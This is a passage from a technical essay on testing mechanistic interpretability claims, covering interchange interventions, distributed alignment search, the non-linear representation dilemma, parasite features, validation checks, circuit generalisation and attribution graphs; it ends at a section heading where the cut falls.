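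Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the complete translation from one to the other. For an intervention $i$ on the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every such $i$,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" stands for the values of all the variables once the model has run. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we should end up with the same values at every step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The alignment supplies that part of the claim.

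Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$, holds the result in component A, and then adds $z$. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Pick a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 8).
2. In the algorithm, replace the base value of $S$, which is 3, with the source value, 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite A with its activation on the source input.
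4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If A actually held $y + z$, the patch would write in 13 and the network would output 1 + 13 = 14, so this experiment can expose a false hypothesis. Repeating it over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_i\,[\,\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\,]$$

Unlike the equation for causal abstraction, this formula ignores every variable except the output. Suppose the network also has a component B, which computes $x + y$ directly from the inputs, and no later component reads B. Someone claims that B copies its value from A. Patching A from (4, 5, 8) into (1, 2, 3) then gives:

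| | A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Network | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The outputs match, so the experiment counts as a success. Patching B changes neither output, so those experiments also succeed and the accuracy is 100%. But the claim about B is false. A probe wouldn't reveal the error either, because B has the right value in every ordinary run.

A hypothesis can match the network's outputs even if one of its steps corresponds to nothing in the network. Suppose B is always 0, and the hypothesis is that it records whether $x + y$ is even. No translation of B's values into "odd" and "even" can work, since 0 would have to mean "odd" on (1, 2, 3) and "even" on (1, 3, 3). The accuracy is still perfect because neither the network's output nor the hypothesis's output depends on B. If a network gives the same answer to every input, any hypothesis about its internal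 steps passes as long as it ends in that answer. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation.

A preference for simple hypotheses would remove idle steps like these, but a false step can also go undetected when the output depends on it. Suppose five components each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network answers by majority vote. Someone claims that two of them check only whether it is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both, with the answer "yes" if at least four checks succeed. Patching one component at a time never contradicts this claim, because changing a single check never alters the answer in the hypothesised algorithm or in the network, where the other four components still agree and form a majority.

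Patching two components together does contradict the hypothesis. With 12 as the base input and 3 as the source, patching the two supposed "at most 10" components should make both checks succeed under the hypothesis, since 3 is at most 10. The two "at least 5" checks already succeeded on 12. That makes four successful checks, so the answer should be "yes". In the network, all five components still indicate that the number is out of range, and the answer is "no". An accuracy figure therefore needs a description of the interventions used to calculate it.

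### Distributed alignment search

In these examples, each variable has its own component, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that hold two binary inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 |
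| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Suppose we want to change the second input from 0 to 1 in the first row. Copying neuron 2 from the second row gives (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to inputs of 0.56 and 1.20, and the network wrongly outputs 0. If we instead undo the tilt, copy the second coordinate and restore the tilt, we get (1.28, 0.60), the correct state for (1, 1). The function that undoes the tilt is an alignment map, usually written $\varphi$.

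Nobody knows the right map $\varphi$ for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. In the original version, $\varphi$ is a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the program applies $\varphi$ to both hidden states, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, applies the inverse of $\varphi$, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts $\varphi$ to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

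DAS therefore has the weakness of any test that compares outputs. Its search also adjusts the map to raise the same score that researchers later report as evidence, so part of a high score may be due to the map.

### How much work the map can do

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that takes two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. One component checks whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer directly from all four bits. No component checks the second pair, but we can work out the result of that check from the other two values. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the final answer is 0, so the second pair must not match. A reversible map can therefore translate this circuit exactly into one that checks each pair separately and then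 compares the results.

Whether that is a legitimate redescription depends on which maps we allow. Philosophers have long debated the same problem for computation in physical systems. On an early view, a system carries out a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition is too easy to satisfy.

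Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. If $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network, with a perfect score, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
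- every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

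The addition example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose the network adds $x$ and $y$ first, but someone claims that it adds $y$ and $z$ first. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 8) as the source, the claim predicts an output of 1 + 13 = 14. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map $\varphi$ can contain, in effect, a table matching hidden states to inputs. The map, rather than the network, can then use this table to calculate that the answer should be 14, and its inverse can return any hidden state that makes the network output 14.

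The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so the team tried to train some, using reversible neural networks as the maps. Their small test network takes two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, two plausible algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, they fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fits no longer seemed to show where the network holds the algorithms' variables. Even when the network's weights were random, the fit reached an accuracy above 80%. A third algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small to do what the theorem allows.

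The next experiment used the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis had one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. A non-linear map gave a perfect score for randomly initialised models of every size. These models have learned nothing and cannot do the task. Their perfect score therefore can't be evidence of a mechanism for picking the right name, and neither can the same score from a trained model with the same kind of map.

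### Linear maps, simple maps and new names

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, an empirical assumption that networks store variables along directions in activation space. If that is right, a linear map can find the variables a network stores and is much less able to fit structure that isn't there. The Pythia results give this some support. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start.

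Researchers have found variables that networks seem to encode non-linearly, and a linear map could miss these. Assuming linear encoding and then citing the resulting scores as evidence for it is also circular. Sutter, Minder and colleagues lean towards the hypothesis that encoding is linear, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Geiger and colleagues worry that the hypothesis is too restrictive to build into the theory. They would treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test.

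A less restrictive option is to penalise complicated maps, because the network need not compute whatever the map computes. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, maps with only one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score, which suggests that training had made the variable easier to read and change. It is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity, and researchers who train probes argued about this for years without settling it. It would help to train equally complex maps on a copy of the network with random weights and report the difference in accuracy. On the name task, this comparison should distinguish trained from random models when the map is simple, but not when it has eight layers.

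The remaining reply is to test the map on new data. A map that works by memorising which activation belongs to which input should fail on inputs it has not seen, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. This seems the best of the three replies, since it doesn't require us to know how networks encode variables. But testing on ordinary held-out pairs was not enough, because the maps passed on those and failed only when the names were new.

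### Parasite features

Later work shows that the first reply is also open to objection. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can connect two unrelated parts of a network's computation, and that the combination can score highly. They tested a deliberately nonsensical hypothesis, that a masculine subject leads to a singular verb and a feminine subject to a plural one ("the man is", "the woman are"). Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction that separates sentences by gender and another that changes whether the next verb is singular or plural.

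A linear map can link the gender direction to the verb direction, so that a difference in gender moves the state along the verb direction. To see when this works, suppose the model favours a plural verb when the state is above 2 on the verb direction and a singular verb when it is below −2. All the sentences have singular subjects and are at −3 on the verb direction. On the gender direction, masculine sentences lie between −6 and −5 and feminine ones between 5 and 6. The map turns each unit of difference in gender into $k$ units of movement along the verb direction.

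- Swapping in the value from a feminine sentence changes the gender coordinate of a masculine one by at least 10. To get from −3 to above 2, we need $10k > 5$, so $k$ must be above 0.5.
- Swapping in the value from another masculine sentence changes it by at most 1. To stay below −2, we need $k$ to be less than 1.

Any $k$ between 0.5 and 1 therefore gives the verbs that the false rule predicts for these swaps. The general condition in the team's theorem has the same form. Let $g$ be the distance from the states to the nearest verb threshold, $s$ the spread within one gender, $t$ the farthest that a state may have to travel along the verb direction, and $d$ the smallest gap between the genders. If the two directions aren't parallel, a suitable linear map exists whenever

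$$\frac{g}{s} > \frac{t}{d}$$

With the numbers above, the left side is 1/1 = 1 and the right side is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. The condition does not require the model to use gender when it chooses a verb. The team proves a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

This resembles the subspace patching illusion, but the model uses the verb direction in ordinary text, and the gender direction may be useful for other tasks. A check for silent pathways might therefore miss the problem.

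Because the rule about verbs is implausible, the team also looked at a hypothesis that researchers take seriously. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it may use a variable that records whether to carry a 1. If so, changing that variable while the model adds 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, found one that changed the answers as predicted.

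Several results suggest that this variable is also spurious. The team moved test prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates. Moving a prompt to where prompts with the opposite carry value normally sit did not change its answer. Answers changed by 10 only when the team moved prompts to parts of the plane away from the ordinary prompts. A map of the same kind could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes little sense if the signal is the model's carry.

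The ablation result is less clear. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is tiny but larger than we would expect from removing a random plane, and the team notes that self-repair could hide a bigger one. The experiment shows that the model hardly needs the plane, but it doesn't quite show that the model makes no use of it.

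Testing on new inputs is a weak defence against parasite features. The maps did well on held-out test sets, but a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects should usually do so for unfamiliar sentences too. The prompts' positions before any intervention, which can be seen only by looking at the internal values, were more informative. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts each sat in the region that produces their own verb form. For the nonsensical rule, feminine sentences sat in the singular region until someone intervened.

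### Four checks on the internal steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of checks that includes such a comparison. They divide the network and the hypothesised algorithm into the same number of sequential parts. The function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after part $i$ into the algorithm's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations.

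Here $N_i$ is part $i$ of the network, $N_{\le i}$ is everything up to and including it, and $N_{>i}$ is everything after it. The same notation applies to the algorithm $H$. For every $i$, each equation in the table should hold for at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs $x$.

| Check | Equation | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ | The network's value after part $i$ with the value the algorithm reaches by itself |
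| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{<i}(x)))$ | The same, but the algorithm starts part $i$ from the network's own previous value |
| Prefix replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ | The network's answer with its answer after the algorithm has done everything up to part $i$ |
| Component replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{<i}(x)))))$ | The same, but the algorithm does only part $i$ |

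In the addition example, prefix equivalence would require that component A's activation on (1, 2, 3) translates to 3. The replaceability checks would require that the network still outputs 6 when the activation for 3 is written into A. Interchange intervention accuracy measures something like replaceability, though Palumbo and colleagues note that it involves no separate translation back into activations. It does not measure whether the equivalence checks hold.

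A chain of correct parts is correct, but small errors in the parts can add up because they can fall on different inputs. If each part is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, a chain of $i$ parts is only guaranteed to agree with the network on a share $1 - i\epsilon$. With an error rate of 5%, that guarantee falls to zero at 20 parts. If the errors are independent, all 20 parts are right on only 36% of inputs ($0.95^{20}$). For replaceability, there isn't even a weak guarantee without further assumptions, such as that every part of the network is reversible.

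Small errors in a hypothesis can also grow. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the hypothesised algorithm does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, but after enough steps the two simulated pendulums are in completely different positions. Whether this makes the hypothesis a bad one depends on whether it is meant to describe the procedure or to predict the outcome.

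### Logical formulas and modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues tried the checks on a small transformer that they trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a logical formula with up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "A or not B". The network has to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. It was right 99.76% of the time.

The team hypothesized that the network works in three steps. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula against particular assignments out of the 32 possible. Finally, the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is sufficiently active. The team wrote two sets of labels for the neurons. In the simple set, a neuron is active if any of a few assignments satisfies the formula. In the detailed set, some assignments can also switch a neuron off.

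The error rates in the table are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. Where two figures appear, the first is for the detailed labels and the second for the simple ones.

| Check | After parsing | At the 34 neurons | At the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
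| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 0.4% |

The simple labels are better at predicting the answer but worse at predicting the neurons, so someone who compared only outputs would choose the less accurate account of the internal steps. The figures of 18.2% and 30.9% sound worse than they are because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons differs from its label, but this applies equally to both sets of labels.

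The table also shows that errors don't always accumulate. Almost a fifth of the formulas have a mislabelled neuron, yet the algorithm's final answer is wrong for only 1.3%, because several neurons recognise the same satisfiable formula and one is enough. Errors did accumulate when the team deliberately damaged the first part of the algorithm by replacing 1% of its clauses with random ones. The component checks on the later parts gave the same results as before, but the prefix equivalence error rose to 21.2% at the neurons and 3.2% at the answer.

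Two choices made the hypothesis look better. The first was to count "A or B" and "B or A" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference and the second layer largely ignores it. Without this choice, the parsing error would be 85%. The second choice is more questionable. The team counted a neuron as active above 0.5 when translating activations into symbols, but set active neurons to 2 when translating back, a level the neurons do not consistently reach. Without this boost, replacing the neurons changed 24.9% of answers with the detailed labels and 13.5% with the simple ones. Part of the match in outputs therefore depends on stronger signals than the network consistently produces.

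Their other case is a transformer, previously studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. According to the published account, it represents the numbers as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the largest total. With suitable translations, the checks found no errors on the test set, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate.

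That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sines and cosines take continuous values, which never match exactly, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two values count as equal. For the middle step, they treated values as equal if the values had identical effects on every later step, in both the network and the algorithm. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the equivalence checks failed on essentially every input. The near-perfect result therefore shows that the differences in the middle step don't affect the answer, which is close to what comparing outputs would have shown. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

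The freedom to choose translations also limits what the checks can rule out. Suppose a component holds $1/x$, a later one turns this back into $x$, and someone claims that the first component holds $x$. Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two accounts, because swapping one value swaps the other. If the translation $\alpha_i$ has to be linear, prefix equivalence can reject the false account, since no straight line fits the curve $1/x$ at more than two points. But if $\alpha_i$ can be any function, it can invert the value, and the false account passes. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that an analyst should prefer the account that leaves less of the computation to the translation.

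They also sketch how the checks would apply to the name circuit in GPT-2 small, but they did not run them because the published description doesn't fully specify details such as how the model combines the outputs of several heads that do the same job. To compare internal values, researchers first have to state what each value should be, and a circuit diagram with labelled heads often doesn't include that information.

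### Two inputs that are always equal

A hypothesis can match a network at every internal step and still be wrong about which component causes the output. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. One component copies the first input, another copies the second, and the output depends only on the copy of the first. The two inputs are equal in all the data considered.

Suppose someone claims that the second input determines the output through the component that actually copies the first input. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), this account gives the right values for the input, the component and the output. It also correctly predicts the effect of setting the component to 0 or 1. It therefore satisfies the definition of causal abstraction, at least when the interventions are on internal variables, and it would pass all four of Palumbo and colleagues' checks without error. But on (1, 0) it predicts 0,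 while the network outputs 1.

Restricting the account to equal inputs would prevent the false prediction, but it wouldn't repair the explanation. People do want explanations of how a model handles typical inputs, even if unusual inputs would break them. But even on (1, 1), the output is 1 because of the first input, and the account attributes it to the second. In such a small network, the weights would show the error at once. In a large one, the practical remedy is to find or construct inputs on which the account's prediction differs from the network's output.

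### A parallel with climate models

Philosophers of science have met a similar problem in computer simulation. A climate model couples submodels of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and clouds, and its developers adjust these until the whole model fits the observed climate reasonably well. An error in the cloud submodel may then offset an error in the ocean submodel. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg have argued that the parts of such models depend on one another so heavily that it is very hard to attribute the whole model's successes or failures to any one of them. A good overall fit is therefore only limited evidence that the cloud submodel, for example, is accurate.

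The same reasoning applies when a hypothesis about a network has several steps and a flexible alignment map, especially if the map was fitted to the final output. The map or a later step can mask an error in one step, as happened with the mislabelled neurons in the 2-SAT network.

We can examine an artificial network much more closely than the climate. Nobody can rerun last year's weather with different clouds, and measurements of the oceans are incomplete. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, computing power is the only limit on what we can observe and change in an artificial network. Researchers can record any component's value on any input and compare it directly with the value the hypothesis assigns to it. They still need a translation between the two, and the comparison is much more convincing if they choose that translation without using the output score.

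## Prediction on new inputs and finer-grained tasks

Choosing a translation without looking at the output score guards against one kind of lucky match, but a search over circuits can produce another. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a certain test. A researcher who picks one false hypothesis and then runs the test will usually see it fail. If a program tries 100 false hypotheses on the same test, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

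$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

How much a success should raise our confidence depends on how likely it was if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{false})}$$

If a true hypothesis passes the test 90% of the time and a false one passes 5% of the time, passing multiplies the odds of a hypothesis chosen beforehand by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Passing hardly changes the odds of a hypothesis selected by the search, because the search was almost certain to find one that passes. The sixth premise therefore requires successful predictions about inputs and questions that were not used to find the hypothesis.

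Whether a result could have influenced the hypothesis matters more than when the prediction was made. Even a long-known fact can support a hypothesis if nobody adjusted the hypothesis to fit it. A prediction provides little support, even when made in advance, if nearly every rival hypothesis makes it too. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, connect this to an old argument in the philosophy of science that it would be a strange coincidence for a false theory to keep succeeding at difficult predictions. Their main example is networks trained only to classify photographs. After a linear fit, the networks' internal activations predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual areas. Untrained networks and the wrong layers of trained ones did worse, which suggests that the prediction was difficult.

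### Which predictions risk the most

The table lists predictions of the hypothesis that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and outputs the other one, ordered roughly from least to most risky.

| Prediction | Example | How a false hypothesis could still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out prompts of the same form | New names in the old templates | A shortcut that works in the templates keeps working |
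| Reworded prompts | "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" | The shortcut may not depend on the wording |
| New variants of the task | Three people, or letters instead of names | The variants may share the same shortcut |
| The model's specific mistakes | Which sentences lead it to answer "John" | Some sentences may be hard for any procedure |
| Interventions not used in the search | Reversing the position signal makes the model prefer "John" | The intervention may open a normally silent pathway |
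| Side effects on other tasks | Ablating the name movers harms other text that needs a name copied, but not verb agreement | General damage may happen to affect the same tasks |

A prediction's precision matters as much as its position in the table. "Ablating this head will change the output" would be true of many heads. Predicting the new answer or the size of the change is a stricter test, because the prediction is more likely to fail if the hypothesis is wrong. Side effects come last in the table because predicting them requires specifying both what will break and what will keep working.

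Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the neurons Yavuz studied mattered for reworded questions but much less for other two-step questions.

### One task or several?

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on new variants of four tasks. They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each variant, kept 5% of the model's edges (about 1,600 in GPT-2 small), and measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other variants. In the name task, one variant has three people (John and Mary give a drink to Sam), another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and a third adds a distracting sentence about Mary. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

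| Circuit found on | Two people | Three people | Distracting sentence | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 73% | 42% | 61% | 56% |
| Three people | 68% | 56% | 72% | 61% |
| Distracting sentence | 55% | 37% | 56% | 53% |
| Letters | 60% | 67% | 56% | 83% |

The two-person circuit scores 31 points lower on prompts with three people. Rai and colleagues conclude that such circuits are specific to a dataset and that calling them general circuits for a task is misleading. People's categories may not match the way a model divides up its work, so the claim that a set of prompts forms one task is itself a hypothesis about the model.

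The 31 points overstate the effect of using the wrong circuit, though. Even the circuit found on three-person sentences reaches only 56% on them, 14 points more than the two-person circuit. The letter circuit reaches 67% on the same sentences, which suggests that the search did not find the best circuit of that size. GPT-2 small itself is also much less accurate on the three-person variant, at 61% compared with about 99% on ordinary sentences.

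The change from names to letters is better evidence of a real difference, because each circuit falls well short on the other's prompts. This also happened when the team measured each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it. In a more detailed analysis, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and found only seven in which the circuits failed in both directions by more than the noise in the scores. The pair of names and letters was among them in all three models.

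Differences between the circuits' edges are harder to interpret, because even circuits found on two halves of the same prompts overlapped by only 0.58, where 1 means identical. Random circuits overlapped by 0.03. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two people, three people and the distracting sentence overlapped by 0.54 on average, barely less than the circuits from the two halves. The circuits for names and for letters overlapped by 0.30.

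A circuit with a high score can also combine two mechanisms, and the score alone doesn't reveal this. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits on the name task, on a task where the model continues a repeated list of names, and on an equal mixture of the two. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 63% on its own task and 24% on lists. The list circuit scored 60% on lists and −47% on the name task. The circuit from the mixture scored 63% on both, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the other two circuits.

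Their proposed method groups prompts by which edges seem important on each, then finds a circuit for each group. On a mixture of tasks in GPT-2 small, every group contained prompts from only one task, and three-person and letter prompts ended up in separate groups. The circuits averaged 86% faithfulness, compared with 64% for a single circuit. Part of that gain comes from scoring each test prompt with whichever circuit did best on it, which also greatly raised the scores of circuits from random groups. The more informative result is that the circuits did well on their own kind of prompt and scored near zero on the rest. Circuits from random groups did not show this pattern.

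The distracting sentence also tests whether the circuit predicts GPT-2's mistakes. It mentions that Mary was on the phone, so both names occur twice before the blank. If GPT-2 rules out the wrong name because it is repeated, it should have trouble here, and so should a circuit that counts names. Wang and colleagues predicted this weakness from their circuit, and GPT-2's accuracy did fall, to 68%. This is one of the better pieces of evidence for their account, because an account of how a model succeeds need not predict when it fails. But a model that relied only on repetition could not choose between the two names, so 68% suggests that GPT-2 also uses something else, such as which name is closest to the verb.

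### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, from 2025, describe how a model reaches its answer on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
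2. Run the model on a prompt. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling in layer normalisation at their values from that run, and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. With attention and scaling fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the weak connections, group similar features, and propose an explanation.
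5. Test it by changing the features' contributions in the original model.

The correction terms guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt, so that match is no evidence for the explanation, and the evidence has to come from the interventions. Without those terms, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the model in only about half of cases.

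For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for instance, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". General damage to the model is very unlikely to produce those answers, so predicting them is much riskier than predicting a drop in the logit for "Austin". The results are good evidence that the features can supply the intermediate answer. They don't show that the model relies only on this route, and the graph also contains a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

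Some interventions used values well outside a feature's ordinary range, and replacing Texas with something that isn't a state tended to require a stronger intervention. In those cases, the premise that the network's internal states are realistic is less certain.

The two papers describe other limits. The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. They also leave out features whose inactivity matters, and the correction terms can contain important steps that nobody has interpreted. The substitute may also reach the right values by a different procedure from the model's. A feature that reads an early layer can write directly to a much later one, so the substitute may do in one step what the model does in two. When the researchers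 changed a feature in both the substitute and the model, the effects matched less closely over successive layers.

Later work has begun to test the method more systematically. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether activating it will steer the model's behaviour. This test covers many features, so it is less likely to mislead than a few striking examples. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism that is already known, which leaves researchers less freedom to accept whatever explanation a graph suggests.

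### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer found to store a fact is the best place to change it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Restoring the clean activations at one layer then brings back some of the answer's probability, and the amount recovered is the layer's score. Hase and colleagues also edited the same facts at different layers and measured how well each edit worked. The tracing scores gave almost no information about which layer was best to edit. The layer's number alone predicted editing success far better, because some layers were good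 places to edit whatever the fact.

This refutes the practical claim that causal tracing shows where to edit. It is weaker evidence about where the model stores the fact, because an edit can override a fact without changing its source. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the logit for "Paris" and layer 9 normally adds nothing to any city. An editor who makes layer 9 add 6 to the logit for "Rome" will change the answer, even though the original fact is still stored in layer 5. An edit can also succeed outside the normal mechanism through the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

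Removing a fact should be a fairer test than overriding it. Hase and colleagues also tested removal and several other kinds of edit that resemble causal tracing more closely. Tracing scores still explained at most a few percentage points of the variance in edit success beyond what the layer number explained. The difference between removing and overriding therefore isn't enough to defend the claim that tracing finds where a fact is stored. But removal is also an imperfect test, because an edit can suppress an answer at a late layer and leave the stored fact intact.

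Editing is a fair test when the hypothesis makes a prediction specific to the edit. For example, if layer 5 supplies the city for every question about the tower, removing its contribution should also affect answers to reworded questions and questions about the country, but not answers about the tower's height. An edit in layer 9 might change only the original answer, so checking whether the model says "Rome" on one prompt can't distinguish these cases.

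### Why finer tasks leave fewer candidates

Cao and Yamins argue that a harder task makes it easier to infer a mechanism. They call this the contravariance principle, because the set of possible solutions shrinks as the difficulty rises. Their subject is the similarity between artificial networks and brains, but the argument also applies to a network and a proposed circuit:

1. One test is harder than another if every candidate that passes the harder test also passes the easier one.
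2. The harder test therefore leaves the same candidates or fewer.
3. If a test is hard enough, the candidates that remain are alike in the ways that matter for the task.
4. The network and the proposed circuit both pass such a test.
5. They therefore probably work in similar ways.

The second step follows from the definition in the first, and Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. The argument is most likely to fail at the third step. They support that step with cases of convergent evolution, such as the similar fins of unrelated swimming animals. But they accept that a task may have several very different solutions, and that two systems may be alike because of shared history rather than because the task required it.

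To see how a finer measure rules out candidate circuits, suppose GPT-2 and two circuits give these made-up probabilities. "Mary" is the right answer to both sentences, but GPT-2 gets the second one wrong.

| Sentence | Source | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | KL divergence from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | Circuit A | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
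| 1 | Circuit B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | Circuit A | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| 2 | Circuit B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Circuit B gets both answers right and Circuit A gets only one, but Circuit A matches the model's full distributions almost perfectly, including its mistake. Circuit B doesn't distinguish between the two sentences. The choice of measure also mattered for Chen, Jin and colleagues, whose rival circuits became more alike when they had to match full distributions.

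The principle also counts against starting with the simplest version of a task, as most circuit studies do when they use short sentences from a few templates. Cao and Yamins advise against this because a simple task has many different solutions. A large model also has far more capacity than such a task needs, and Cao and Yamins note that making a network smaller is another way to constrain it.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn part of the argument into theorems about pairs of layered networks. They count a unit as used if the task brings out its non-linear behaviour and the next layer responds to it. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which a layer can do the task, and $d$ the number of units it has. If a linear map (plus a constant) translates one network's activations exactly into the other's, at this layer and the next, then

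$$\text{share of units that match one to one} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

With $m = 80$ and $d = 100$, at least 80% of the units in the first network have a counterpart in the second, up to rescaling. With $d = 1{,}000$, the guarantee falls to 8%. Other theorems assume only that the last layers match and show that the earlier layers match too, again for minimal networks on hard tasks. GPT-2 small is far from minimal for picking names, since it has whole groups of backup heads, so these results give little reassurance about the name circuit.

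### Same behaviour, different mechanism

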